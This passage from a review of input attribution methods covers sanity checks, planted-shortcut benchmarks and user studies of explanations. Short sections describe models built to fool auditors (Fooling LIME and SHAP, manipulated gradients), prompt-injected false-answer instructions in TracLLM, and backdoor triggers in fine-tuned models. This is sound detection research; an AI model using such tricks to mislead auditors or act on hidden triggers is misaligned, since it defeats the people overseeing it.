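Both critiques accept that scores should depend on the model. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check on whether scrambling has any effect, but object to using the size of the effect to rank methods. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that, with well-chosen tasks, the condition is too weak to separate the existing methods. A failure is therefore a reason to recheck the task and the similarity measure before discarding the method. Some failing methods can also be modified to pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) did this for gradient times input and LRP by having the possible labels compete for each pixel.

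### Results on text classifiers

Text lacks the black backgrounds and sharp outlines that caused trouble with images. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, ran both tests on a BERT model that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, but used only about ten sentences. Scrambling the top layer alone brought the median similarity between the old and new integrated-gradients scores close to zero. Training on shuffled labels also changed the highlights. The researchers' explanation is that a token's embedding has many dimensions with no visible pattern, and positive and negative values cancel when the scores are summed across them.

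Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, found a gloomier result for four BERT-family models on four datasets. They compared two trained models that differed only in the random starting weights of their final layers, and also compared a trained model with a copy whose final layers had been scrambled. For each pair, they took the top-scoring quarter of tokens in each text from each model and divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either. Two random quarters would overlap by about 14%.

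| Method | Two trained models | Trained and scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

Only KernelSHAP clearly distinguished a working classifier from one with a random final stage. However, Zafar and colleagues left the whole language encoder intact, which is an extreme case of the partial scrambling that Binder and colleagues criticise. If the encoder had already learned to identify emotional words, the classifier's output would still depend heavily on them even with a random final stage.

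The two studies also treat signs differently, which probably accounts for much of the conflict over integrated gradients. Kokhlikyan and colleagues kept the signs, while Zafar and colleagues used the length of each token's score vector, which is never negative. As with the image of the bird, scrambling seems to change which words count for or against the output more than it changes which words get large scores. A developer looking at unsigned highlights would miss the changes in sign. However, the gradient methods did much worse with signed scores in most of Zafar and colleagues' deletion tests.

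In those deletion tests, Zafar and colleagues removed tokens in order of score until the prediction changed. Surprisingly, every method beat random order even on the scrambled models. On one scrambled BERT classifier, KernelSHAP needed only about half as many removals as random order. The researchers count this as a failure, which seems too harsh. A scrambled classifier still computes something from its input, and a faithful method should find the words that most affect its output. But the result does show that beating random order is weak evidence that a method's scores reflect what a model learned in training.

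The two trained models made nearly the same predictions, yet their top quarters differed noticeably. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) compared 100 equivalent versions of CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, trained to classify journalistic texts. In the two short texts examined, every token received some relevance from at least some of the versions. The scores are not necessarily wrong, since a text often contains several words that point to the same answer and each model may rely on different ones. But a developer who retrains a model to remove a shortcut will see the highlights change even if the retraining fixed nothing. To tell a fix from random variation, the developer would need to know how much the highlights change when only the random seed differs.

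### Current language models

Current chatbots use decoder-only models, which read text from left to right and predict the next token. A search of preprints found no scrambled-weight or shuffled-label test of input attribution on such a model, though one may exist. Anyone with an open model could run the weight test with little compute, by scrambling a copy of the weights and scoring the same prompt again for the same target token. The label test has no obvious counterpart in pretraining on ordinary text, but it would work for a model fine-tuned on labelled examples.

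*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) comes closest. It tests whether scores from an open language model can stand in for scores from a closed one, so it has to measure how much of the agreement between two models is meaningless. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and each sentence received a score. The researchers then shuffled one model's scores among sentences that shared a property unrelated to their content, and on which each model had given the same answer. After shuffling, the median squared correlation across 55 pairs of models was still 0.175, and the highest was 0.266. The median corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that both models had relied on the same sentences.

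### Conflicting and manipulated scores

A developer still has to choose between methods when all of them depend on the model. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues (2022), *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Krishna and colleagues also surveyed data scientists, who often resolved such conflicts with ad hoc rules of thumb. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because gradients and ablations measure different things and can both be right.

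Researchers, too, can favour a method because its highlights look sensible. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared three methods on DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, and recommended integrated gradients for debugging. Integrated gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful". The paper judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted words could plausibly have influenced the prediction, which does not show whether they did.

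In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights in recurrent text classifiers, an older design, often agreed poorly with gradients and ablation, and that very different weights could leave a prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, without showing that a trained model would produce them. They also argued that an explanation isn't worthless just because another one exists. Their reply supports using attention as a possible clue, but it gives developers no reason to trust an attention map without checking it against the output.

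Someone can also build a model that gives misleading scores. Adding $0.001\sin(5000x)$ to any smooth model $f(x)$ changes the output by at most 0.001 but can change the slope by as much as 5, so the gradient may point the wrong way while the predictions stay the same. Integrated gradients is largely unaffected by this change because it averages the slope over the whole path. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang and colleagues (2020) similarly merged BERT-based models with a second network whose much larger gradients dominated the result, for instance by concentrating it on words like "the", without affecting the predictions.

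Methods that mask the input have a different weakness, because masked inputs don't look like real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack and colleagues (2020) built classifiers for tabular data that detected the altered inputs and made unbiased predictions on them, while still discriminating on real cases. This matters most to auditors examining someone else's model. Developers debugging their own models have little reason to fear sabotage, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that gradients or responses to masked text are informative.

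### Dead salmons and the right comparison

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that studies of neural networks have a deeper form of the same problem, because many methods return convincing explanations even for networks with random weights.

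The proposed remedy turns the scrambling test into a statistical one. The researcher chooses a measure $T$ of how well the explanation fits, such as the correlation between attribution scores and the measured effects of edits. The researcher computes it for the real model, repeats the analysis on $B$ randomised copies, and calculates

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T_{\text{real}}\}}{B+1}.$$

A test with only 20 copies can reach the usual 5% threshold, because its smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

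The paper's own experiments test probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activity. Probes for sentiment beat random guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test found no layer where they differed detectably from probes on 100 randomised versions of the model. The words themselves carry much of the sentiment, and enough of it remains after random layers process the words for a probe to detect it. The warning also applies to other tools for studying a model's internal activity. The paper cites earlier work in which sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite this activity as a few active features, found seemingly interpretable features in randomly initialised transformers.

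A dead salmon has no emotional responses to find, but a randomised network does respond to its input. A perfectly faithful input attribution method could therefore score equally well on the real model and every randomised copy, and so fail to reach significance. The test is suitable for checking whether a model learned in training to rely on a word, but not for the narrower question of whether deleting the word would change a particular output, which the developer can check by deleting it.

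Randomised copies also can't help choose between explanations that fit equally well. For the moderation model that flags either "kill" or "shoot", one explanation can name "kill" and another "shoot", and either word is enough to trigger the flag. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a more basic problem than statistical error, and recommends either asking the model more varied questions or reporting all the explanations that fit.

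The paper's framework does not apply to studies of what people understand, but the paper warns that benchmarks of usefulness can also produce dead salmons. An experiment with developers could guard against this by including a placebo group shown highlights computed from a scrambled copy of the model. If that group found as many faults as the developers shown the real scores, any advantage the real scores had over the no-explanation control would have come from something other than information about the model, such as the highlights prompting people to read more carefully.

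## Benchmarks with a planted shortcut

Attribution scores that depend on the model can still point to the wrong words. Checking for this requires knowing which words the model relied on, and nobody knows that for an ordinary model. Researchers therefore plant a shortcut by training a model on data in which a chosen word reveals the label. They confirm that the model has learned to use that word, then check whether an attribution method ranks it first. Bastings and colleagues had developers who look for shortcuts in mind when they designed such a test for text classifiers.

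### The six steps

1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a single word that determines the label.
2. Add synthetic examples to a real dataset. Each is a real text with the cue inserted and the label set to match the cue. Build a separate test set in which every text contains the cue.
3. Train one model on the original data and another on the mixture. Both should do about equally well on the original test set.
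4. Verify that the model trained on the mixture relies on the cue.
5. Run each attribution method on the synthetic test texts.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the cue.

The datasets were SST2 (sentences from film reviews, about 20 tokens long), IMDB (whole reviews, about ten times longer) and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The cues were two tokens, #0 and #1, that appeared nowhere in the original texts. In the single-token shortcut, the presence of #0 or #1 determines the label. In the token-in-context shortcut, it does so only if another special token is also present. In the ordered-pair shortcut, both #0 and #1 are present and the first one determines the label. Real shortcuts can also depend on more than one token. For example, a "3" in a film review means little unless "out of 10" follows it.

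For the two-token shortcuts, Bastings and colleagues also inserted a single cue token into some of the ordinary training texts without changing their labels, so that one token alone did not predict the label.

The models were BERT and an LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. On the synthetic test sets, every model trained on a mixture scored at least 99.7%. The models trained on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing, so no other words revealed the labels. Training on a mixture lowered accuracy on the original test sets by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would have missed the fault.

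Training favoured using the context token, but the accuracy figures don't quite verify that the models did so. Every text in the token-in-context test set contains that token, so a model that ignored it could still score 100%.

Bastings and colleagues measured success in two ways. If the cue has $k$ tokens, precision is the share of them that appear among the $k$ highest-scoring tokens, averaged over the test set $D$:

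$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|\text{top}_k(x)\cap\text{cue}(x)|}{k}.$$

Mean rank is how far down the list a reader has to go, on average, to find the whole cue. If a text's two cue tokens rank 1st and 40th by attribution score, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 40.

### Which methods found the cue

The table gives the range of precision across the three datasets. All the scores explain the model's logit.

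| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient, averaged | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
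| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.28–0.79 | 0.14–0.47 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.85 |
| LIME, 3,000 masked copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

For BERT, the gradient norm was nearly perfect and gradient times input did badly, even though the gradient norm is the simplest method in the table and some researchers had dismissed it because it has no sign. For the LSTM, gradient times input found all the single-token cues, while the gradient norm typically found only one token of a pair. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this.

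A method that did well on an easy shortcut could do badly on a harder one. On IMDB reviews with the LSTM, the precision of gradient times input fell from 1.00 when the shortcut was a single token to 0.35 when it was a token in context. Its mean rank on the harder shortcut was 212, worse than the 161 of a random ranking, which suggests that one of the cue tokens often received a strongly negative score. LIME had a similar problem with BERT on the same task. Its precision was 0.77, so it put both cue tokens in the top two places in at least half of the texts. But its mean rank was 97, so in the remaining texts a developer would have had to read, on average, at least about 200 places down the list to find the whole cue.

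Small settings mattered as much as the choice of method. A token's gradient is a vector with hundreds of components, which a gradient method has to reduce to one number, such as the vector's length or the average of its components. Positive and negative components cancel in an average, so the vector (3, −3) has a length of about 4.2 but an average of 0. Using the average instead of the length cut the precision of BERT's gradients from 0.99 to 0.41 on single-token shortcuts.

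The best baseline for integrated gradients also varied. For single tokens in IMDB reviews, BERT's precision was 0.99 with mask tokens, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding. In the short SST2 sentences, padding did best, at 0.79, and zeros worst, at 0.29. With the mask baseline, explaining the probability instead of the logit reduced precision on toxic comments from 0.69 to 0.27. Taking ten times as many steps changed little. These figures come from one training run per model, so small differences may be noise.

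### Choosing a method for an unknown fault

Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm to anyone who uses BERT and suspects that the shortcut is a simple combination of words. The advice is sound for that case, but a developer with a different model can't tell from this table which row to trust, and would have to rerun the protocol with the type of shortcut they suspect. A developer who already suspects a particular word can test it with less work by adding it to some texts and checking whether the predictions change. The protocol is therefore most useful for choosing a method to search for words that nobody suspects yet, and the choice is good only if the unknown shortcut resembles the planted ones.

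For the BERT classifier, "eastwood" had the highest gradient norm in its sentence but the lowest score under gradient times input and LIME. The benchmark results favour the gradient norm, so the name probably mattered, but they don't settle this case. The methods may also disagree less than they seem to, because gradient times input and LIME give signed scores. Their lowest score can mean that a word pushed strongly against the predicted label, which is compatible with a large gradient. The gradient norm can't confirm this, but the developer could test it directly by replacing "Eastwood" with another actor's name.

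An earlier benchmark shows how a poor setting can make a method look ineffective. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) added "dragon" to positive reviews and "lizard" to negative ones in 30% of the SST training examples. With a BERT classifier, the planted word received the highest score in only 12.1% of cases for gradients and 13.5% for integrated gradients. Their appendix says they averaged each token's gradient vector, partly to keep the sign. Bastings and colleagues blame this averaging for the poor result.

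Averaging probably isn't the whole explanation, since Bastings and colleagues got 41% with averaged gradients on almost the same data. Another difference is that Pezeshkpour and colleagues used "dragon" and "lizard", ordinary words that BERT already knew. They also reported no test showing that the classifier relied on these words, so some of the scores counted as misses may have been correct.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues were promoting a different approach, which finds the training examples that most influenced a prediction and then highlights words in them. Their best variant looked for words that separated the most influential examples from the least influential, and it found the planted word 99% of the time. The approach requires access to the training data, which most developers who build on someone else's language model lack.

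### Cues planted in prompts

Classifiers learn shortcuts from training data, but a generative model can also pick one up from its prompt. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) gave models ten worked examples, all but one of which fitted two rules. For example, "aa → aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling them. The decisive example, "vvv → vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. An attribution method succeeded if it ranked the decisive example in the top two, which happens 20% of the time by chance.

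They fine-tuned six models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on the tasks before testing them. Ablation generally did best, as expected, since removing the decisive example makes the task ambiguous. Among the gradient methods, the gradient norm was usually the most accurate, and integrated gradients were the least accurate on all six tasks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to integrated gradients, because the other methods used contrastive attribution, with the answer under the rival rule as the alternative. Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models, so results from small models may not apply to current ones.

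In one task, ablation ranked the decisive example first only 56% of the time. The rule was to copy either the letter in a fixed position or the letter that differed from the others. When Ye and colleagues removed the decisive example, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model still answered correctly 98% of the time if the rule was position, but only 0.5% of the time if it was difference. The model defaulted to the position rule, so when that rule was correct, removing the example changed almost nothing and ablation gave it a low score. The benchmark counts these low scores as errors, but they may be faithful, because the model could usually answer correctly without the example.

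Written reasoning made attribution harder. Ye and colleagues had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model work through the letter-adding task step by step before answering. The gradient norm put the decisive example in the top two 38% of the time. Ablation did so 17% of the time, which is below chance, and assigned 82% of the total score to the model's own reasoning. Walker and Ewetz's CAGE method tries to solve this problem by tracing influence back through generated text. Ye and colleagues also excluded every question that a model got wrong, so they didn't test whether the methods can explain errors.

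Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) did test wrong answers in *TracLLM*. They took documents averaging 10,000 to 18,000 words and inserted, at five random places, an instruction to give a particular false answer. They then tried to identify which 100-word passages had caused Llama 3.1 8B to give that answer. In a second test, they added five false passages about each question to a search database, and the model answered from the 50 passages retrieved. The table gives the range of precision across three datasets for each test, and the time taken in the first test.

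| Method | Inserted instructions | False passages | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.05–0.08 | 0.11–0.33 | 7–11 |
| Ablation | 0.17–0.21 | 0.24–0.34 | 182–464 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.68–0.79 | 0.71–0.82 | 418–1,043 |
| LIME | 0.72–0.90 | 0.74–0.83 | 362–648 |
| Asking the model to cite the cause | 0.21–0.25 | 0.61–0.74 | 2–3 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94–0.98 | 0.75–0.87 | 4–5 |
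| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 0.78–0.89 | 359–645 |

The gradient norm was nearly perfect on BERT, but here it did little better than picking passages at random, which would be right about 3 to 6% of the time. Ablation failed because removing one copy of the instruction left four others, so the answer hardly changed. It failed for the same reason on the moderation model that flags either "kill" or "shoot".

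TracLLM scores large groups of passages, discards the low-scoring groups, splits the rest in half and repeats until single passages remain. In the first test, at least 94% of the passages it picked contained part of an inserted instruction, but it missed 16 to 23% of such passages. A much simpler method, which gives the model one passage at a time and measures how likely the false answer becomes, did almost exactly as well in about a hundredth of the time. The simpler method works because each copy of the instruction is enough on its own to produce the false answer. It would fail if the answer depended on combining passages. For example, if one passage said that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone would lead the model to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie.

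These results are more encouraging for debugging than the BERT ones because they come from a generative model that gave a wrong answer when given a long document. A person would need a long time to read 18,000 words. But an instruction to output a false answer is conspicuous, and a text search for that answer would also find it. Neither test compared attribution with a text search.

### Triggers trained into generative models

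The closest equivalent of the Bastings protocol for generative models would be to train a model to misbehave whenever its prompt contains a trigger, and see whether input attribution ranks the trigger first. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no such test, though one may exist. Researchers have planted such triggers to evaluate other tools. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), the token "TY" at the start of an instruction changed the sentiment of the reply, and the task was to find the poisoned training examples. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a trigger made the model continue in French. Some internal features scored highly because they helped to produce the French words, even though changing them did not control the behaviour. Input attribution could similarly give a high score to a word that isn't the trigger, such as a French name in the prompt that also raises the probability of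 French output.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that looks for a backdoor trigger without needing a prompt that contains it. The method reads the early layers of a suspect model and scores all 49,152 vocabulary tokens. In one example, the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the method returned "ledger" as its top candidate, although it was given no information that the model had a trigger. Input attribution can't do this because it only scores words in a prompt it is given. The benchmark also includes decoys, phrases that resemble the trigger and appear in training but are paired with honest behaviour, so a method can't succeed by picking out any phrase that training made special.

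Researchers mostly use easier tests to evaluate new input attribution methods for generative models. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) report that their best methods beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 comparisons across six language models, but they compared the methods by the effect of deleting high-scoring tokens. A deletion test can show that a ranking contains influential words without showing that it contains the word responsible for a fault.

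### Planting text that should score zero

Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, planted text that had no effect on the output instead of a shortcut. Their tool, FeatureSHAP, divides a prompt into meaningful parts, such as one requirement for a program, and estimates each part's Shapley value. They inserted an irrelevant sentence, such as one about zebras navigating caves by sonar, and kept only the cases where the output was identical with and without it. A good method should give that sentence a score near zero.

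FeatureSHAP gave the sentence only 1 to 5% of the total score on average, compared with 16 to 19% when scores were random. The test covered two tasks, writing code and summarising it, and four models (three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and GPT-4.1 nano). The median was zero for every task and model. In a harder version, the inserted text was part of another prompt from the same dataset, and FeatureSHAP gave it 1 to 4%.

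This test is useful for catching gross errors, but it is easy to pass. Plain ablation would always give the inserted sentence a score of exactly zero, because the researchers had already discarded the cases where adding it changed the output. A method that put the whole score on the first line of the original prompt would also pass. In the harder version, Vitale and colleagues also asked GPT-5 mini to guess the scores from the prompt and output, without access to the model that produced the output. It gave the inserted text 1 to 3%, about as little as FeatureSHAP did. The test therefore does little to separate faithful scores from plausible ones.

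The discarded cases may matter more to a developer. Of 1,140 code-writing tasks, only 127 to 395 remained, depending on the model. The researchers dropped about 13% because the prompts had too many parts, and more than half because a nonsense sentence changed the code. Many of these changes may have been trivial, since a single different character was enough for exclusion. Still, a developer would want to know why a prompt's output changes for no good reason, and the test leaves those prompts out.

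### Limits of a planted word

Planted cues suit input attribution because they are words, but models also learn shortcuts that don't depend on any single word. Some classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another tend to answer yes if the second sentence reuses the words of the first. Pezeshkpour and colleagues point out that every word of the second sentence then also appears in the first, so a perfect method might highlight the whole second sentence and still not reveal the pattern. A chatbot that agrees with confident users may pose the same problem, since confidence can be spread over a whole message.

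Planted cues are also unusually strong. Those in the Bastings protocol determine the label almost every time. Numerical ratings in IMDB reviews are a naturally occurring shortcut, but when Pezeshkpour and colleagues changed each rating to the opposite extreme, only 38% of the predictions flipped, because the rest of the review also affected them. Gradients put a rating among the top five tokens in 64% of those reviews and integrated gradients in 78%, even though both used the averaging that had done badly on "dragon" and "lizard". Results on planted cues may therefore underestimate a method as well as overestimate it.

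#0 is a new token, so a method might also give it a high score because it is unfamiliar, whether or not the model relies on it. The Bastings protocol has no decoy to rule this out, such as a third new token that appears equally often but predicts nothing.

Unlike a developer, the tester also knows how long the cue is and that every test text contains it. Precision can therefore count just the top one or two tokens, while a developer has to collect suitable texts and then decide how far down each list to read. For a single-token cue, someone with the training data could skip attribution and count how often each word appears with each label, which would immediately expose #0.

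Finally, these benchmarks count a ranking as correct when the cue is at the top, without testing whether a person would notice the problem. "#0" stands out in a film review, but "dragon" might not, particularly if the film is a fantasy, and a developer could easily think the highlight was sensible. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues showed integrated-gradients highlights to graduate students who did not know the planted words, the students identified them 32% of the time.

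## Experiments on predicting what a model will do

Experiments on simulatability test whether people learn anything about a model from explanations of its outputs. Participants see how a model behaved on some inputs, with or without explanations, and then predict its output on others. If explanations help people understand how the model works, participants who have seen them should predict better than a control group that hasn't. Someone who understands why the moderation model flagged "kill the lights before we shoot" should expect it to flag "kill the lights before we film" as well.

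### Designing a fair test

In forward simulation, participants study examples of the model's behaviour and then predict its output on new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input with the model's output and predict the output for an edited version of that input. The counterfactual test is closer to debugging, since a developer with one bad output wants to know which edits would change that output.

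Both tests are easy to run badly. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, were the first to combine four safeguards. One was to test people only on inputs whose explanations they had not seen, because an explanation can reveal the answer. A LIME display, for example, includes the model's predicted probability. Another was to measure how well people predicted after seeing the same examples without explanations, since people can learn from the examples alone.

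The third safeguard deals with people who predict a review's true sentiment instead of the model's output. Hase and Bansal's film-review classifier was right 81% of the time, so someone who always gave the true sentiment would also predict the classifier correctly 81% of the time. They chose test inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, which reduces that strategy's success rate to 50%. Finally, they required a prediction for every input. Otherwise, an explanation that covers only a few cases could score well because people would skip the rest.

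### Five methods, two kinds of data

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them took a second test with a different dataset and method. After exclusions, the analysis covered 39 tests and 2,166 predictions. The text model was a bidirectional LSTM that classified single sentences from film reviews. The tabular model was a small neural network that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

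Each participant saw one of five kinds of explanation per test. LIME listed five features with their weights. Anchor gave a rule consisting of a few words or values that nearly guarantee the prediction. Decision Boundary showed a series of edits that would flip the prediction. Prototype used a modified model that classifies an input by its similarity to a stored example. It showed that example and the features that mattered most to the match. Composite combined the other four. Only LIME is purely an input attribution method, though Prototype's feature scores come from a form of ablation.

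In the forward test, people studied 16 examples and then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the output for the same new inputs again. They couldn't look back at the examples while predicting. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for up to 32 edited inputs, first without and then with an explanation of the model's prediction for the original input. A program made the edits, which for text meant swapping a few words for similar ones. Half of the edits changed the model's prediction.

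Before seeing explanations, people correctly predicted the model's output 62.7% of the time on text and 70.7% on tabular data. The table shows the change in percentage points after they saw explanations, with 95% intervals. The two right-hand columns regroup the same responses by type of test.

| Method | Text | Tables | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.3 ± 8.8** | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
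| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the results in bold, for LIME on tables and Prototype in the counterfactual test, were statistically significant. With twenty comparisons at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about one significant result. No method clearly helped with text.

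These results do not establish that LIME works for tables and fails for text, although they are often read that way. LIME's effect on text could be anything from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 11. Its estimated gain is about 10 points larger for tables than for text, but the interval around that difference is roughly ±13 points if the estimates are independent. There is still a plausible reason to expect a difference. Every row of a table has the same columns, so a person who learns from 16 examples that one column matters can use that knowledge on the next row. Two film reviews may share hardly any words that carry sentiment.

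The design may also have underestimated how much the explanations helped, because some participants reported that they struggled to remember what they had learned by the time they had to predict. However, no group took the test twice without explanations, so part of any gain could have come from seeing the same material a second time.

One of the counterfactual items shows how a local explanation can fail. The model had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. In the edited version, "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid", and the prediction flipped to negative. LIME's five words included all three that changed, but each had a weight below 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91, so a reader would reasonably conclude that changing them couldn't matter much. However, LIME estimates its weights by removing words,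 not by replacing them as the edit did. After people saw explanations, only 7 of 13 responses were correct, and no method improved on its earlier result.

### High ratings, little benefit

Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME got the highest average rating on both text (4.8) and tables (5.4), though it added only one point to accuracy on text. Composite was second on tables and nearly tied with Prototype for second on text, but produced no clear gain in accuracy on either.

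In the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal compared each rating with whether the same person then predicted correctly. A rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for tables. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that there may be a weak relationship within those ranges, but a developer couldn't use the ratings to pick out the explanations that help people predict the model.

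In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024), participants predicted the verdicts of detectors of AI-written text. Those who saw LIME explanations performed 13% worse afterwards, a statistically significant drop, yet participants rated LIME the most useful of three methods. SHAP had the best measured result, though its gain was not statistically significant, and participants tended to say it had not helped them understand how the detector worked.

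People can also become more confident with little gain in accuracy when they read a language model's written explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. When they could read GPT-4's own explanation of its answer to a related question, their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, and their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

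### Editing reviews with the model running

Hase and Bansal's participants couldn't test a model on their own inputs, which any developer can do. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) let all participants do this, including the control group. Their models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are only about 60% accurate at this task, so participants had few preconceptions about which words should matter. One model was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word, and the other was a BERT classifier. Both were nearly 90% accurate.

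The 173 participants were crowdworkers, about 25 to a group. Each first guessed the model's verdict on a review, then had three minutes to edit the text to make the model less confident in that verdict. The edits had to preserve the reviewer's account of the stay. Changing "My husband and I" to "We" was allowed, but adding a false complaint about rude staff was not. The model's prediction and confidence updated as people typed. The treatment groups also saw highlights, which updated too, during the 20 training reviews but not the 10 test reviews. One test review followed every two training reviews, so people had less to remember than in Hase and Bansal's forward test.

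Highlights did not significantly improve people's guesses of the model's verdict. For BERT, accuracy was 57% in the control group, 56% with LIME and 57% with integrated gradients. More surprisingly, accuracy for logistic regression was 54.5% with highlights and 53.1% without, even though the highlights faithfully showed the model's weights. To predict a verdict, a person has to add up the weights of all the words in a review, which few people can do by eye.

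Editing separated the groups much better. The table gives the results for BERT, with the fall in confidence in percentage points.

| Shown during training | Fall in confidence, training | Fall in confidence, test | Verdicts flipped, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10.7 | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| LIME | 10.2 | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 16.5 | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| Weights from a linear imitator | 22.6 | 14.9 | 21.3% |
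| The same weights and a list of cue words | 29.9 | 23.6 | 31.6% |

The linear imitator was a simple word-weight model that Arora and colleagues trained to copy BERT's labels on 13,700 other hotel reviews. It matched BERT on 88% of them. One group saw the imitator's weights as highlights, and another also saw the 20 words that counted most towards each label. Only that second group did clearly better than the control after the explanations were removed, by 14.3 points of confidence (interval 8.7 to 19.9).

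The list of cue words probably helped for several reasons. Cue words apply to any review, so people could still use them in the test phase, whereas a highlight from LIME or integrated gradients describes only one review. Highlights can only mark words already in the text, which suggests what to delete. The list also showed people what to add, and about 18% of their insertions in the test phase contained a cue word. In addition, the list summarised thousands of predictions, while each participant saw the model's response to only about 225 texts. The imitator's highlights without the list produced a smaller gain of 5.0 points, with an interval that just included zero, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the list. The list describes how the model behaves in general, which standard input attribution doesn't do.

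For logistic regression, participants who saw the weights lowered the model's confidence by 21.3 points in training, compared with 8.0 in the control group. In the test phase, the difference shrank to 3 points. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant, but the confidence interval from their regression runs from −0.2 to 6.0, which includes zero.

The study measures understanding in the test phase. The training phase is arguably more relevant to debugging, because a developer can keep the highlights on screen while working. In that phase, people shown integrated gradients highlights flipped 23.6% of BERT's predictions, compared with 15.0% in the control group. The estimated gain was 8.8 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 16.9. This is modest evidence that attribution scores can help people more than editing the input and rerunning the model alone.

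LIME didn't help even while it was on screen, although participants followed its highlights. With LIME, 67% of first word substitutions fell on the top fifth of highlighted words, a higher share than with any other method. But edits to those words were less effective than edits to words highlighted by integrated gradients.

### Trained agents in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use software as the participant. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced SimEvals, which train a machine-learning model, called the agent, to answer the same question as a participant from the same information. If the agent can't answer from an explanation, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information, and researchers can drop it before recruiting anyone.

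Chen and colleagues compared their agents with Hase and Bansal's participants on the income data.

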